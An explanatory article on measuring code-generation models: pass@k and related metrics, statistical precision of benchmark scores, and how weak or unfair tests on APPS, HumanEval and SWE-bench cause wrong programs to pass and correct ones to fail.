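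The best sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's choices are, also depends on k. For a smaller version of Codex, it was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. A higher temperature produces more varied programs, and pass@100 counts a problem as solved if any one of them works.

### Choosing which programs to submit

Someone who asks a model for a function usually wants one program, and may have no tests to choose it with. pass@k assumes a perfect selector, one that finds a passing program whenever the k samples include one. It is therefore an upper bound on what any real method of selection can achieve with the same samples. (More samples also give wrong programs more chances to slip through a weak suite.)

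The bound can be far above what a real selector achieves. Codex-S, a version of Codex further trained on standalone functions, solved 37.7% of HumanEval with one sample and 77.5% with 100 samples and a perfect selector. When Chen and colleagues instead picked the sample with the highest average log-probability per token, the score was 44.5%, a gain of 6.8 percentage points out of a possible 39.8.

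Li and colleagues evaluated AlphaCode with n@k, the share of problems a system solves when it generates k programs but may submit only n of them to the hidden tests. The system can choose which to submit using only what a human contestant would see, such as the worked examples. In this notation pass@k is k@k, and the measure in *SPoC* is close to 1@k. Li and colleagues mainly used 10@k, because contests penalize wrong submissions. To reduce noise, they generated more than k programs, simulated the selection on many random subsets of size k and averaged the results.

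AlphaCode first discarded every program that failed the examples. This removed more than 99% of the samples but could still leave thousands. A second model then generated new test inputs, and the system grouped the remaining programs by their outputs on these inputs. It submitted one program from each group, starting with the largest group. Li and colleagues suggest that this works because correct programs tend to behave alike, while wrong ones fail in different ways.

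With 1,000 samples per problem, the largest model solved 21.0% of the CodeContests validation problems in ten submissions. With a million samples it solved 34.2%, a gain of only 13 points from a thousand times as many samples. If the ten programs had been picked at random, the extra samples would not have changed the solve rate on average. Even with selection, the solve rate was well below pass@k.

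Chen and colleagues tested filtering alone on APPS. They kept only those of their 1,000 programs per problem that passed the three examples in the task description, then calculated pass rates for those programs.

| Codex on APPS | Introductory | Interview | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pass@1 | 4.14% | 0.14% | 0.02% |
| Raw pass@100 | 20.20% | 2.04% | 1.05% |
| Raw pass@1000 | 25.02% | 3.70% | 3.23% |
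| Filtered pass@1 | 22.78% | 2.64% | 3.04% |

On introductory problems, one program chosen at random after filtering did better than 100 unfiltered attempts and came close to the upper bound of 25.02%. But filtered pass@1 is a 1@1000 score, so comparing it with another model's ordinary pass@1 would ignore the other 999 programs generated.

Filtering does not always help. A small AlphaCode model solved 17.67% of introductory APPS problems with five unfiltered programs, but 14.36% with five chosen from 1,000 by the same kind of filter. One possible cause is that faulty or badly extracted examples made the filter discard correct programs.

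### Best of five on APPS

Hendrycks and colleagues also gave their models five attempts and kept the best result for each problem. On introductory problems, GPT-Neo's test case average rose from 14.7% to 19.9% and its strict accuracy from 3.9% to 5.5%. Codex's strict accuracy more than doubled with five attempts, from 4.14% to 9.65%. Codex may have gained more partly because its programs were separate random samples, whereas GPT-Neo's came from one beam search, which keeps the five most probable continuations at each step and often ends with five similar programs.

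The best-of-five average rewards varied guessing. If one attempt at a YES-or-NO problem always prints YES and another always prints NO, the better of the two will pass at least half the tests. On competition problems, GPT-Neo's average rose from 6.54% to 9.90% with five attempts, while its strict accuracy stayed at zero.

### How precise the scores are

A benchmark is a sample of the tasks a model might face, so its score has sampling error even if the tests are perfect. With one attempt per problem, a score of 50% on HumanEval's 164 problems has a standard error of 3.9 percentage points under the formula used for SWE-Marathon, which gives a 95% interval of about 42% to 58%. A score of 95% on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified has a standard error of about 1 point.

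Running each problem several times helps only up to a point. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, split the variance of an average pass rate into two parts:

$$\frac{1}{M}\left(\tau^2+\frac{q}{N}\right).$$

Here M is the number of tasks, N is the number of runs per task, $\tau^2$ is the variance of the true success rates across tasks, and q is the average over tasks of $\rho(1-\rho)$, where $\rho$ is a task's true success rate. More runs shrink only the second part. Ten runs would cut the standard error from 3.9 points to 1.2 if a model had a 50% chance on every HumanEval problem, but would leave it at 3.9 if the model always solved half the problems and never solved the rest.

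In a simulation with 20 tasks and 20 runs of each, Milletarì and Kundu found a standard error of 7.3 points. Treating the 400 runs as 400 separate tasks gave 2.5 points, about a third of the correct value. The 7.3-point error applies to claims about similar tasks outside the benchmark. For a claim about those 20 tasks alone, enough runs can make the error arbitrarily small.

When two models attempt the same tasks, the difference between their scores can be measured more precisely than their separate standard errors imply, because a hard task tends to lower both scores. On 104 booking tasks, Milletarì and Kundu report 53.4% for a model before further training and 62.7% after it, with standard errors of 3.3 and 3.5 points. The 9.3-point gain had a standard error of 1.1 points, compared with 4.8 if the two scores were treated as independent.

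Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, directly measured how much scores vary between runs. They tested three open models on SWE-bench Verified with two scaffolds (the software that lets a model run commands and edit files) and two temperature settings, running each of the 12 combinations ten times. The gap between the best and worst run of the same combination ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points.

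Setting the temperature to 0, which should make the model always choose the most probable token, did not remove the variation. Rounding errors and the way servers batch requests can still change which token it chooses. In one pair of runs at temperature 0, the model's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens, then one run continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first searched a single file and put its patch in the wrong place, while the second searched the whole directory and solved the task.

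Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, at the typical level of noise, detecting a 2-point improvement takes about nine runs of each agent, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes about 36. They assume a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. These runs would establish a difference on those 500 tasks, but not necessarily on others.

### Success in every attempt

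A high pass@k is useful to someone who can check each result and try again. Someone who lets an agent work unsupervised cares more about how often it fails. To measure this, Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k, the probability that all k attempts succeed, in their 2024 benchmark τ-bench, which tests agents that use tools and talk to users. For a task with success probability p, pass^k is $p^k$. At p = 0.7 and k = 5, pass^k is 17% while pass@k is 99.8%.

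The estimator again counts selections, this time those that contain only correct programs:

$$\frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

With 3 correct programs out of 10, the estimate for k = 2 is 3/45, or 0.067. Squaring the observed rate gives 0.09. This shortcut overestimates on average, while the corresponding shortcut for pass@k underestimates.

Bjarnason and colleagues report both measures for five attempts:

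| Model and scaffold | pass^5 | pass@1 | pass@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview on R2E-Gym | 15.5% | 34.4% | 52.9% |
| Devstral-2 on nano-agent | 49.1% | 63.5% | 76.2% |

DeepSWE-preview solved more than half of the tasks at least once in five tries, but fewer than one in six in all five. Devstral-2 had a narrower gap, but it was still 27 percentage points.

Training can change one measure and barely affect another. Milletarì and Kundu compared Qwen-3.8-27b before and after reinforcement learning on Thinkingbox, a benchmark of simulated business tasks. After training, pass@1 was 4 to 15 points higher in all five business areas. The difference was no longer statistically significant for pass@5, and the two versions were almost indistinguishable on pass@20, so reporting only pass@20 would have hidden the improvement. They conclude that training mainly made the model more reliable on tasks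 it could already solve sometimes.

### Repeated runs in recent evaluations

Bjarnason and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that most papers on agents still reported pass@1 from a single run, and that few stated how many runs they had used. Some developers now average several runs. According to the website Agentpedia, Anthropic's SWE-bench Verified scores of 95.0% for Claude Fable 5 and 95.5% for Claude Mythos 5 are averages over five trials. The difference is 2.5 tasks out of 500, which is little evidence that either model is better at such tasks.

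Larger differences are easier to interpret. The software vendor Vellum reports that Claude Fable 5.1 scored 52.6% and Fable 5 scored 24.7% on Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific work in a command-line environment. The standard errors were between 3.5 and 4.5 points, so chance is very unlikely to explain the gain.

Other evaluations report how many tasks a model solves in at least one attempt and how many it solves in every attempt. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on data analysis in several stages, uses three attempts per task. On one group of 48 tasks, GLM-5.3-Flash succeeded at least once on 26 and all three times on 15. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), which introduced Thinkingbox, uses 20 attempts at each of 507 tasks, or more than 10,000 runs per model.

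*Pdb or Not to Be* (2026) adapts pass@k to test whether running two different agents once each is more likely to solve a problem than running one agent twice. One agent uses an ordinary command line and the other uses a Python debugger. The paper uses three runs of each to estimate the chance that at least one of the pair succeeds.

*Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) runs each pairing of coding agent and model 52 times on a single task. These runs show in detail how much the results vary on that task, but the pairings could rank differently on another task.

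## Wrong programs that pass the tests

Running a benchmark many times makes its score more precise but doesn't correct for weak tests. If a wrong program passes the test suite, the harness records a success. This is a false acceptance, which many papers call a false positive. For example, ChatGPT's solution to HumanEval problem 58 passed three of the original tests by luck but returned unsorted lists for other inputs.

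### How wrong programs get through

Some test suites are too small to catch wrong programs reliably. Some problems in the APPS test set have only two tests. If the answer is always YES or NO, a program that guesses at random has a one in four chance of passing both, compared with about one in two million for 21 tests. Hendrycks and colleagues thought lucky passes were very unlikely when a problem has many possible answers.

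More tests help little if they repeat the same case. *From Benchmark Data To Applicable Program Repair* (Chandramohan, Jancic and colleagues, 2025) describes a bug in a Java library that reads command-line options. The library should convert text to a decimal number if the text contains a decimal point and to a whole number otherwise. The relevant tests use only decimals such as 4.5, so a patch that turns every input into a decimal passes, and it would still pass if ten more tests of the same kind were added.

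Other suites leave out the unusual inputs on which programs tend to fail. For contest problems, this is partly because Codeforces shows only part of any test longer than about 400 characters, so datasets copied from the site lose many of the longest inputs. Li and colleagues warn that a high average number of tests can hide these gaps, because some problems have far fewer tests than average and some tests check similar cases.

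Developers usually write a repository's tests to check their own fix, and they have little reason to anticipate the mistakes in someone else's. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from seaborn, a Python library for drawing charts. The task was to make a curve-fitting function handle missing values in its two input lists, x and y. The developers' test has missing values in both lists, and a patch from an IBM agent passes it. The patch removes the missing values from each list separately, then stops with an error if the lists have different lengths, so the function fails when only x has a missing value.

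### Two meanings of "false positive rate"

Two published estimates of the false positive rate on APPS differ widely, but both can be right because they use different denominators. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that less than 1% of wrong programs pass on problems with two tests, while Li and colleagues estimate that 60% of the programs accepted on the benchmark are wrong.

Hendrycks and colleagues took every problem with two or three tests that GPT-Neo 2.7B had apparently solved and checked by hand whether its program was correct. Of the 12 programs that passed two tests, 8 were wrong, as was 1 of the 6 that passed three tests. GPT-Neo had correctly solved 4 of the 890 problems with two tests, so the tests had accepted 8 of its 886 wrong programs, or 0.9%. The same calculation for three tests gives 1 of 760, or 0.1%. Both rates assume that the tests never reject a correct program, which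 the researchers justify by noting that the tests come from websites with many users.

Li and colleagues instead checked how often programs that passed the tests were wrong. For each dataset, they randomly selected 50 problems for which their 1-billion-parameter model had produced a passing program, then read one passing program for each problem.

| Dataset | Programs generated per problem | Average tests per problem | Wrong solutions among the 50 |
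|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 200 | 7.8 | 30% |
| APPS | 10,000 | 21.0 | 60% |
| CodeContests before repair | 1,000,000 | 12.4 | 62% |

The rate for CodeContests fell to 4% after the team added tests and removed problems with weak suites. These figures exclude programs that were correct but too slow, which the team counted separately. The estimates are rough because they are based on only 50 solutions per dataset. The 95% confidence interval for APPS runs from about 46% to 74%.

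The APPS team's own check gives similar results when errors are counted as a share of accepted programs. With two tests, 8 of the 12 accepted programs were wrong (67%), and with three tests, 1 of 6 was wrong (17%). In statistics, the false positive rate is the share of wrong programs that pass, and the false discovery rate is the share of passing programs that are wrong. Papers on code generation often use "false positive rate" for both.

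How far to trust a reported success depends on the share of successes that are false. GPT-Neo's strict accuracy of 1.12% on APPS is 56 problems out of 5,000. If the manual check covered the same programs, at least 9 of those 56 successes (16%) were false, and nobody had checked the problems with four or more tests. Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that their benchmark had less noise than most datasets labelled by people. That may be true of all 5,000 pass-or-fail results taken together, but the successes were much less reliable than the failures.

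### How rare errors can dominate the successes

The two rates differ most when a model solves very few problems. Let $p$ be the share of its programs that are correct, and $f$ the probability that a wrong program passes the tests. If every correct program passes, correct programs that pass make up a share $p$ of all programs, and wrong programs that pass make up $(1-p)f$. The share of accepted programs that are wrong is therefore

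$$\frac{(1-p)f}{p+(1-p)f}.$$

Suppose that 0.1% of a model's programs are correct and the tests accept 0.9% of the wrong ones. Out of 100,000 programs, 100 correct ones pass, and so do about 899 wrong ones. About 90% of the accepted programs are therefore wrong, even though the tests reject more than 99% of wrong programs. Most positive results can be false for the same reason when doctors screen for a rare disease.

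With $f$ still at 0.9%, the result depends heavily on the model's ability:

| Share of programs that are correct | Share of accepted programs that are wrong |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90% |
| 1% | 47% |
| 10% | 7.5% |
| 50% | 0.9% |
| 90% | 0.1% |

$f$ can rise as models improve. A weak model's wrong programs often crash or print nonsense, which almost any test detects, while a strong model is more likely to write a program that works on ordinary inputs and fails on a few unusual ones. If $f$ were constant, false acceptance would almost disappear as models improved, but a rising $f$ slows that decline.

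### Why more attempts make it worse

Suppose a model can't solve a certain problem, but each of its programs has a 0.1% chance of passing the tests anyway. With one program, the benchmark will almost certainly record a failure. With 1,000 independent programs, the chance that at least one passes is

$$1-(1-0.001)^{1000},$$

or about 63%, and with 10,000 it is above 99.99%. The problem then counts as solved under pass@k, although the model never solved it. In practice the chance varies between problems, and a good suite may reject every wrong program however many the model writes.

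This helps explain the high rates in Li and colleagues' audit, especially for CodeContests, where the model had a million attempts at each problem. They note that more samples and more complex problems both tend to raise the rate.

A programmer who generates new programs until one passes the tests faces the same problem. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied how far this method can improve a weak model. If $p$ and $f$ are fixed for a problem, allowing more attempts makes it more likely that some program will pass, but doesn't change the chance that the first one to pass is wrong. Across a benchmark, the problems that need many attempts tend to be the ones the model rarely solves, so a larger share of their accepted programs are wrong.

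Stroebl and colleagues generated at least 200 programs for each HumanEval problem with models of different strengths. They accepted programs that passed the original tests, then used the much larger EvalPlus test suite to judge whether those programs were correct. Weaker models' accepted programs were wrong more often, mostly because of a subset of problems with poor tests. For several models, even the accepted programs were correct less often than a single unchecked attempt by GPT-4o, so no number of attempts could have let them match it.

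They also gave each model one point if the accepted program was correct, a penalty if it was wrong and nothing if no program passed. Even when the score ignored computation, the best limit was often fewer than ten attempts. When the penalty was larger than one point, it was sometimes better not to use a weak model at all. The models in this experiment are now old, but the argument about repeated attempts applies to any model and any imperfect test suite.

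### Plausible and correct patches

Researchers working on automatic bug fixing met this problem before language models became the main method. They call a patch plausible if it passes the tests and correct if it fixes the bug without breaking anything else. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) describes two studies from 2015. Martinez and colleagues examined 84 plausible patches for Defects4J, a collection of real bugs in Java programs, and found only 11 correct. Qi and colleagues found that most of the plausible patches they studied had the same effect as deleting a feature. Deleting the code behind a failing test can make the test pass, and the other tests may not cover the deleted feature.

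Those tools searched for a patch that passed tests they could see, so they could fit the patch to the tests. SWE-bench hides its tests from the agent, which makes this harder, but a wrong patch can still pass if the hidden tests don't check the behavior it gets wrong.

Chandramohan and colleagues at Oracle Labs found such gaps when they applied a language model to Defects4J. Their tool produced plausible patches for 75 of 257 bugs, but they warn that this number is a misleading count of the bugs it fixed. In one case, a text-processing library replaced "mb" with "m2" at the start of a word instead of the end. The correct fix is a small change to the search pattern. The generated patch passes every test but still mishandles the input "mb123", which no test includes.

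### Wrong patches on SWE-bench

UTBoost, a system built by Yu and colleagues, compares each accepted SWE-bench patch with the human fix. It uses GPT-4o to write extra tests and runs them on both. If the two behave differently, two of the researchers read the code and decide whether the original tests were too weak. They found weak tests for 23 of the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of the benchmark, and for 26 of the 500 in SWE-bench Verified. The new tests showed that 170 of 599 accepted patches for the Lite tasks (28%) and 92 of 584 for the Verified tasks (16%) were wrong.

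These percentages cover only the tasks with weak suites, so they overstate the share of wrong patches in the whole benchmark. A later study ran UTBoost's tests on 11,041 accepted patches from 30 leading agents on SWE-bench Verified, and only 105, or about 1%, failed.

The UTBoost team also found faults in the software that reads test results from the log. In one Django task, a test's log entry took up two lines, and the software recorded a line of description as the test's name. Correcting such faults exposed 64 wrong patches on Lite and 79 on Verified, many of which the new tests had already caught. Together, the new tests and the corrected software exposed 176 wrong patches on Lite and 169 on Verified. This changed the rank of 18 of 44 agents on Lite and 11 of 45 on Verified. Amazon's agent had led Verified with 55.0%, ahead of devlo with 54.2%, but after the corrections both scored 53.6%.

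Wang and colleagues examined all 877 patches that SWE-bench Verified had accepted from three agents. They first ran every test file in each repository, because the benchmark runs only the test files that the developers changed along with their fix. On average, 7.8% of the accepted patches failed tests in the other files. Counting these patches as failures lowered the agents' scores by an average of 4.5 percentage points.

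They then used a language model to write tests that pass with the human fix and fail with the agent's patch, or the reverse. These tests showed that 29.6% of the accepted patches behaved differently from the human fix. A difference doesn't prove that a patch is wrong, so the researchers read a sample of 77 of these patches. They judged 22 wrong and 4 correct, and couldn't decide on the other 51, usually because the issue didn't say which behaviour was right.

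One of the wrong patches was for SymPy, a mathematics library. SymPy reported an error about imaginary coordinates when a user created an ordinary point with automatic evaluation turned off. The agent's patch removed the error by skipping the check whenever evaluation was off. SymPy then also accepted points that did have imaginary coordinates, and none of the benchmark's tests covered that case. Half of the 22 wrong patches, including this one, met the request in the issue but damaged an existing feature.

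Wang and colleagues estimate from the sample that about 11% of all accepted patches were wrong, which inflated the agents' scores by about 6 points. This estimate counts only patches they were sure were wrong. If all the undecided ones were also wrong, the share would be about 31%. The three agents' ranking stayed the same after the researchers ran all the developers' tests, and even after they removed every patch that behaved differently from the human fix.

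*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) looked for wrong patches more aggressively than UTBoost, which Boxi Yu also led. It generated stronger tests for SWE-bench Verified and ran them on the same 11,041 accepted patches, rejecting 2,184 (19.8%). The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it to fifth place. In a sample of 100 rejected patches, 47 had faulty logic and 35 fixed the main case but missed others.

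All 30 agents changed rank, but this is a poor measure of the size of the errors. UTBoost's tests lowered scores by an average of only 0.7 points, yet they changed the rank of 24 of the same 30 agents. When many agents have almost the same score, regrading a few patches can reorder them.

### Disagreement over which patches are wrong

The 19.8% figure depends on whether the new tests are fair. Yu and colleagues derived them from each task's human-written fix, and a manual check found that the new tests for 53 of the 500 tasks required details specific to that fix. They corrected these tests before calculating the figure. Without those 53 tasks, the new tests would still have rejected 1,683 patches, or 15%.

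Some of the remaining cases are debatable. To resolve one Django issue, developers must change how Django passes a database password to another program. Patches from twenty-five agents work when the password is stored as text but not when it is stored as a number. Yu and colleagues count these patches as wrong because the other program accepts only text. However, their summary of the issue doesn't mention numeric passwords, so a reader could argue that the patches resolve the issue as written.

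In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) rechecked 90 of the labels on Django patches. Two of the three work for Trust My Bot, a company whose software uses AI to review code. Of 60 patches that the SWE-ABS tests had rejected, they reclassified 8 as correct, mostly because the failing test required a detail that the issue didn't specify, such as a function name or error message. They also found errors in 3 of the 30 patches that had passed. This made 55 wrong patches in total. For 32 of them, an AI model judged that the issue might not require the behaviour the failing test checks.

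If the same were true of the whole benchmark, only about 8% of accepted patches would clearly violate a requirement in the issue, which is closer to Wang and colleagues' 11% than to 19.8%. But the stricter standard is also defensible, because a patch that breaks an existing feature is wrong even if the issue never mentions that feature.

The errors in the same 90 patches are not easy to catch by reading the code. Shen and colleagues had three Claude 5.5 models review each patch and allowed them to run their own tests. Even the best combination of model and settings accepted 45% of the wrong patches.

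### Weak tests and stronger models

Stronger models produce fewer wrong programs, but the ones they do produce may be harder to detect. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026) shows both effects in an experiment where three Claude models were asked to patch 112 past security bugs. The patches went through two kinds of test. The first checked whether the input that had crashed the program still crashed it. The second was the test that the developers had added with their own fix.

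The last two columns, calculated from the published results, treat a patch as wrong if it fails the developers' test.

| Model | Passed the crash test | Passed both tests | Share of accepted patches that were wrong | Share of wrong patches that were accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 87 | 49 | 44% | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95 | 54 | 43% | 71% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 101 | 68 | 33% | 75% |

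The newest of the three models produced the fewest wrong patches, and its successes were the most reliable. But the crash test accepted three quarters of its wrong patches, compared with 60% of the oldest model's. Each model was run only once, so the exact figures are uncertain, and some of the developers' tests may have required details that the bug report left out.

The crash test can miss a wrong patch, as a bug in PHP's `range()` function shows. The function crashed when one argument was a decimal number and the other an empty list. One possible patch reports an error unless both arguments are text. This stops the crash and passes all the older tests, but it wrongly rejects a number paired with a numeral written as text, such as 9.9 and '0'. The patch fails the developers' test, which checks that case.

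Le and colleagues also tested the agent with access to the code that triggers the crash. On the 62 bugs in Go programs, the share of Claude Sonnet 4.0's patches that passed the crash test rose from 69% to 95%. The share that passed the developers' test rose only from 42% to 48%, so most of the improvement on the crash test came from patches that still failed the stricter developers' test.

The SWE-ABS results fit the same pattern. The leading agent failed the stronger tests on 37.8% of tasks. The original tests had accepted its patches on some of these tasks, which made up 16.6% of the total. If the stronger tests are right, the original ones accepted about 44% of the agent's wrong patches. On APPS problems with two tests, the tests accepted 0.9% of GPT-Neo's wrong programs. The benchmarks are very different, but the comparison shows that $f$ can be large and can vary widely.

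Wrong programs pass the tests on harder tasks too. Yu and colleagues also strengthened the tests for 150 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a more difficult benchmark on which the best agent at the time scored 45.9%. Scores on those tasks fell by an average of 16.5 points, slightly more than the 14.6 points on SWE-bench Verified.

The agents in these comparisons date from 2025 or earlier, and the best scores on SWE-bench Verified have since reached about 95%. If 10% of the patches accepted at that score were wrong, 9.5% of all tasks would be wrongly counted as solved, nearly twice the 5% counted as failures.

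*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, November 2026) examined 1,854 different patches that passed the tests. Qwen3.5-9B, a small current model, wrote them for tasks from SWE-Gym, a collection of repository tasks for training agents. The researchers counted a patch as wrong only if two AI models judged it wrong and a script showed that it broke something that worked both in the original code and with the human fix. By this standard, 26.1% of the patches were wrong, and another 37.3% were undetermined.

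The true share could be somewhat lower, because when two of the researchers read 15 of the patches labelled wrong, one agreed with the label for 10 of them and the other for 12. It could also be higher, since the rule misses patches that fix only part of the reported problem.

Zhang and colleagues also sorted the tasks by how many of eight attempts passed. The share of wrong patches stayed between 19% and 36% at every level, whereas with a constant $f$ it should fall steeply as tasks get easier for the model. One explanation is that a model can overlook a behaviour that the suite doesn't test and still pass every time, so a high pass rate may mean that the model repeats the same undetected mistake.

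False acceptance is much rarer when the tests are strong. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) asks models to repair programs for problems from LiveCodeBench, a benchmark based on recent programming contests, whose organisers design tests to catch wrong solutions. Of 216 patches that passed the benchmark's tests but differed from the reference solution, LeetCode's official judge rejected only 4, or 1.9%. The repair task probably also lowers the rate, because the model starts with a nearly correct program and has fewer opportunities to introduce a new mistake. Three of the four rejected patches had rewritten much of the original program.

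## Correct programs that fail the tests

A test suite can also fail a program that meets the task's requirements. This false rejection, which many papers call a false negative, makes a model look less capable than it is.

False rejections are harder to prove than false acceptances. One input on which an accepted program gives a wrong answer shows that the tests were too weak. But Aggarwal and Hu (2026) point out in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* that a patch that fails the tests may be wrong, or it may be correct and unfairly rejected. To find out which, someone has to compare the patch with the task description, which is often informal and incomplete.

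### Tests for details the task never mentions

Tests taken from the developers' own fix may check details that the task description doesn't specify. OpenAI calls these narrow tests. Its example is the SWE-bench task pylint-4551, in which a tool that draws diagrams of Python programs must be changed to show the types that programmers have declared in their code. The developers' fix adds a helper function called `get_annotation`, and their test file imports that function by name, but the name doesn't appear in the task description. If a patch produces the right diagrams without a function of that name, the test file fails to load and none of its tests can run.

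Other narrow tests require a specific value. In django-16667, a form for choosing dates crashes when it receives a very large year, month or day. Resolving the issue only requires stopping the crash, but the test accepts only the text "0-0-0" as the result. Aggarwal and Hu note that the form already returns the submitted values for other invalid dates. A patch that does the same for these large numbers stops the crash but fails the test.

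Wide tests check behaviour that the task description leaves out. In the task sympy-18199, a function that solves equations of the form xⁿ = a (mod p) didn't return the solution x = 0 when a was divisible by p. The task describes only this bug, but the developers' change also fixed two other issues, and the tests cover all three. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed the described bug correctly but failed the tests for the other two issues.

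Ding (2026), in *What the Specification Did Not Say*, found that 25 of the 98 graded milestones in SWE-Milestone, a benchmark with chains of dependent tasks, had a test that depended on a name or file path that agents were not told and could not infer. The parts of the software with such a test failed in 80.6% of runs, compared with 48.4% for similar parts without one. Because the affected parts might also have been harder, Ding removed one hidden name at a time from the reference solution. The tests no longer compiled in 126 of 128 cases.

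Ding also checked four other benchmarks. A third or more of the tasks had this problem when the task descriptions were release notes or summaries written by a language model. Almost none had it when people had screened the tasks or written them to match the tests.

### Several right answers and no checker

Suppose a task asks for any two numbers in a list that add up to 10, and the list is 1, 4, 6, 9. Both (1, 9) and (4, 6) are correct. If the harness has no checker and compares the output with one stored pair, it fails every program that returns the other.

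If a correct program chose at random between two valid answers on each of ten such tests, it would match all ten stored answers about once in a thousand attempts. Real programs don't choose at random. One that searches the list in the same order as the reference solution will match every time, while one that searches in the opposite order may never match. The score then depends on similarity to the reference solution, which was the main objection to BLEU. Li and colleagues took this risk when they accepted only the most common human output for CodeContests problems.

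Repository tests can also reject correct programs when they require an exact error message or a particular order for list items. A checker can easily accept any order, but there is no simple rule for judging whether a differently worded error message is clear enough.

### Wrong reference solutions

Expected outputs often come from a reference solution, so a bug in the reference can put a wrong answer in the tests. Liu and colleagues compared HumanEval's reference solutions with their own rewritten versions and found defects in 18 of the originals (11%). Ten had faulty logic, five mishandled unusual inputs such as an empty list, and three were too slow on inputs of reasonable size.

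One of the ten is in problem 124, which asks for a function that checks whether a date is valid. To catch invalid dates in the 30-day months, the original reference rejects a date if this condition is true:

```python
month in [4,6,9,11] and day < 1 or day > 30
```

Python applies `and` before `or`, so it evaluates the condition as "the month has 30 days and the day is below 1, or the day is above 30". The last part applies to every month, so the function rejects 31 December 1999. Putting brackets around `day < 1 or day > 30` would correct the error.

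The original HumanEval tests do not expose this bug, so it did not cause correct programs to fail. It would have if someone had used the reference to produce expected outputs for new dates. A correct program would accept 31 December, the reference would reject it, and the harness would count the program as wrong. Liu and colleagues planned to generate hundreds of new tests per problem this way, so they had to repair the references first.

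Some repository benchmarks include wrong expected outputs. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a February 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, describes a task from flipt, a system for switching software features on and off. The developers had added an operator to check that a value is not in a list, but it mistakenly checked that the value is in the list. They corrected it later, but the benchmark uses the tests from the original change. One test checks whether 3 is absent from a list containing 5, 3.14159 and 4, and the expected answer is "false", so an agent can pass only by reproducing the developers' mistake.

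The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a smaller contradiction, in which a task from the OpenLibrary project asks for a single space but the hidden test expects two.

### Unstable environments

A correct program can also fail because of the machine that runs it. OpenAI found that some tests in the original SWE-bench could fail depending on the operating system or Python version, regardless of the patch. An overloaded machine can also make a correct program exceed its time limit.

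The usual safeguard is to run the human fix first and exclude any task where it fails. A single run catches permanent faults but may miss intermittent ones. The research group Epoch AI runs 484 of the 500 Verified tasks. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, the benchmark's developers have fixed many issues over time, and those that remain hardly affect the total score. Excluding the problem tasks would change GPT-5 Mini's score on one official leaderboard from 59.9% to 59.8%.

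### How strict scoring magnifies bad tests

Under strict accuracy, one bad test is enough to fail a correct program. If each of $m$ tests independently rejects a correct program with probability $e$, the chance that the program fails the suite is

$$1-(1-e)^m.$$

If a correct program has an independent 0.5% chance of wrongly failing each of 100 tests, the chance that it fails at least one, and so fails under strict accuracy, is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 39%. The test case average for such programs would be 99.5%.

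| Number of tests | Correct programs that fail, if each test errs 0.5% of the time |
|---|---|
| 8 (about the HumanEval average) | 4% |
| 21 (about the APPS average) | 10% |
| 100 | 39% |
| 770 (the ProgramBench median) | 98% |

Designers who add tests to catch wrong programs therefore risk losing some correct ones.

The calculation assumes that errors are spread evenly and independently, but in practice they tend to cluster. If all the bad tests belonged to 0.5% of the problems, and every test for those problems were bad, only 0.5% of correct programs would fail. Random faults are closer to independent, because each test is a separate chance for the machine to stall.

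Partial credit limits how much a few bad tests lower a correct program's score, but it helps little when one problem makes a whole test file fail. In pylint-4551, a missing function name stops a test file from loading, so a correct patch fails every test in that file. The average pass rate on the tests the patch should repair would also be close to zero.

### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

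OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 partly to remove unfair tests. Three engineers reviewed each of 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, and OpenAI kept 500. In February 2026, OpenAI reported on a second review of the 138 of those 500 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every flaw they reported.

They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. The task counts and the last column below follow from the published percentages.

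| Main flaw | Share of the 138 tasks | Number of tasks | Share of all 500 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow tests | 35.5% | 49 | 9.8% |
| Wide tests | 18.8% | 26 | 5.2% |
| Other | 5.1% | 7 | 1.4% |
| Total | 59.4% | 82 | 16.4% |

The 59.4% applies only to a sample of tasks that a model often failed. Unfair tests make models fail, so such a sample will contain an unusually large share of tasks with unfair tests. The 82 flawed tasks are about 16% of the benchmark's 500 tasks.

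That 16% is a minimum, because the engineers did not review the other 362 tasks. o3 passed those consistently, so their tests accept some correct patches, but they may reject others. OpenAI did not publish its label for each task, as Ganhotra (2026) complains in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, so outsiders cannot easily check the result or recalculate scores without the flawed tasks.

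### The audit of SWE-bench Pro

In the same February post, OpenAI recommended that developers report results on SWE-bench Pro instead. Its makers had tried to prevent unfair tests. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* explains that human experts rewrote each task as a problem statement and a list of requirements, with interface details where needed, and checked the tests for relevance and random failures.

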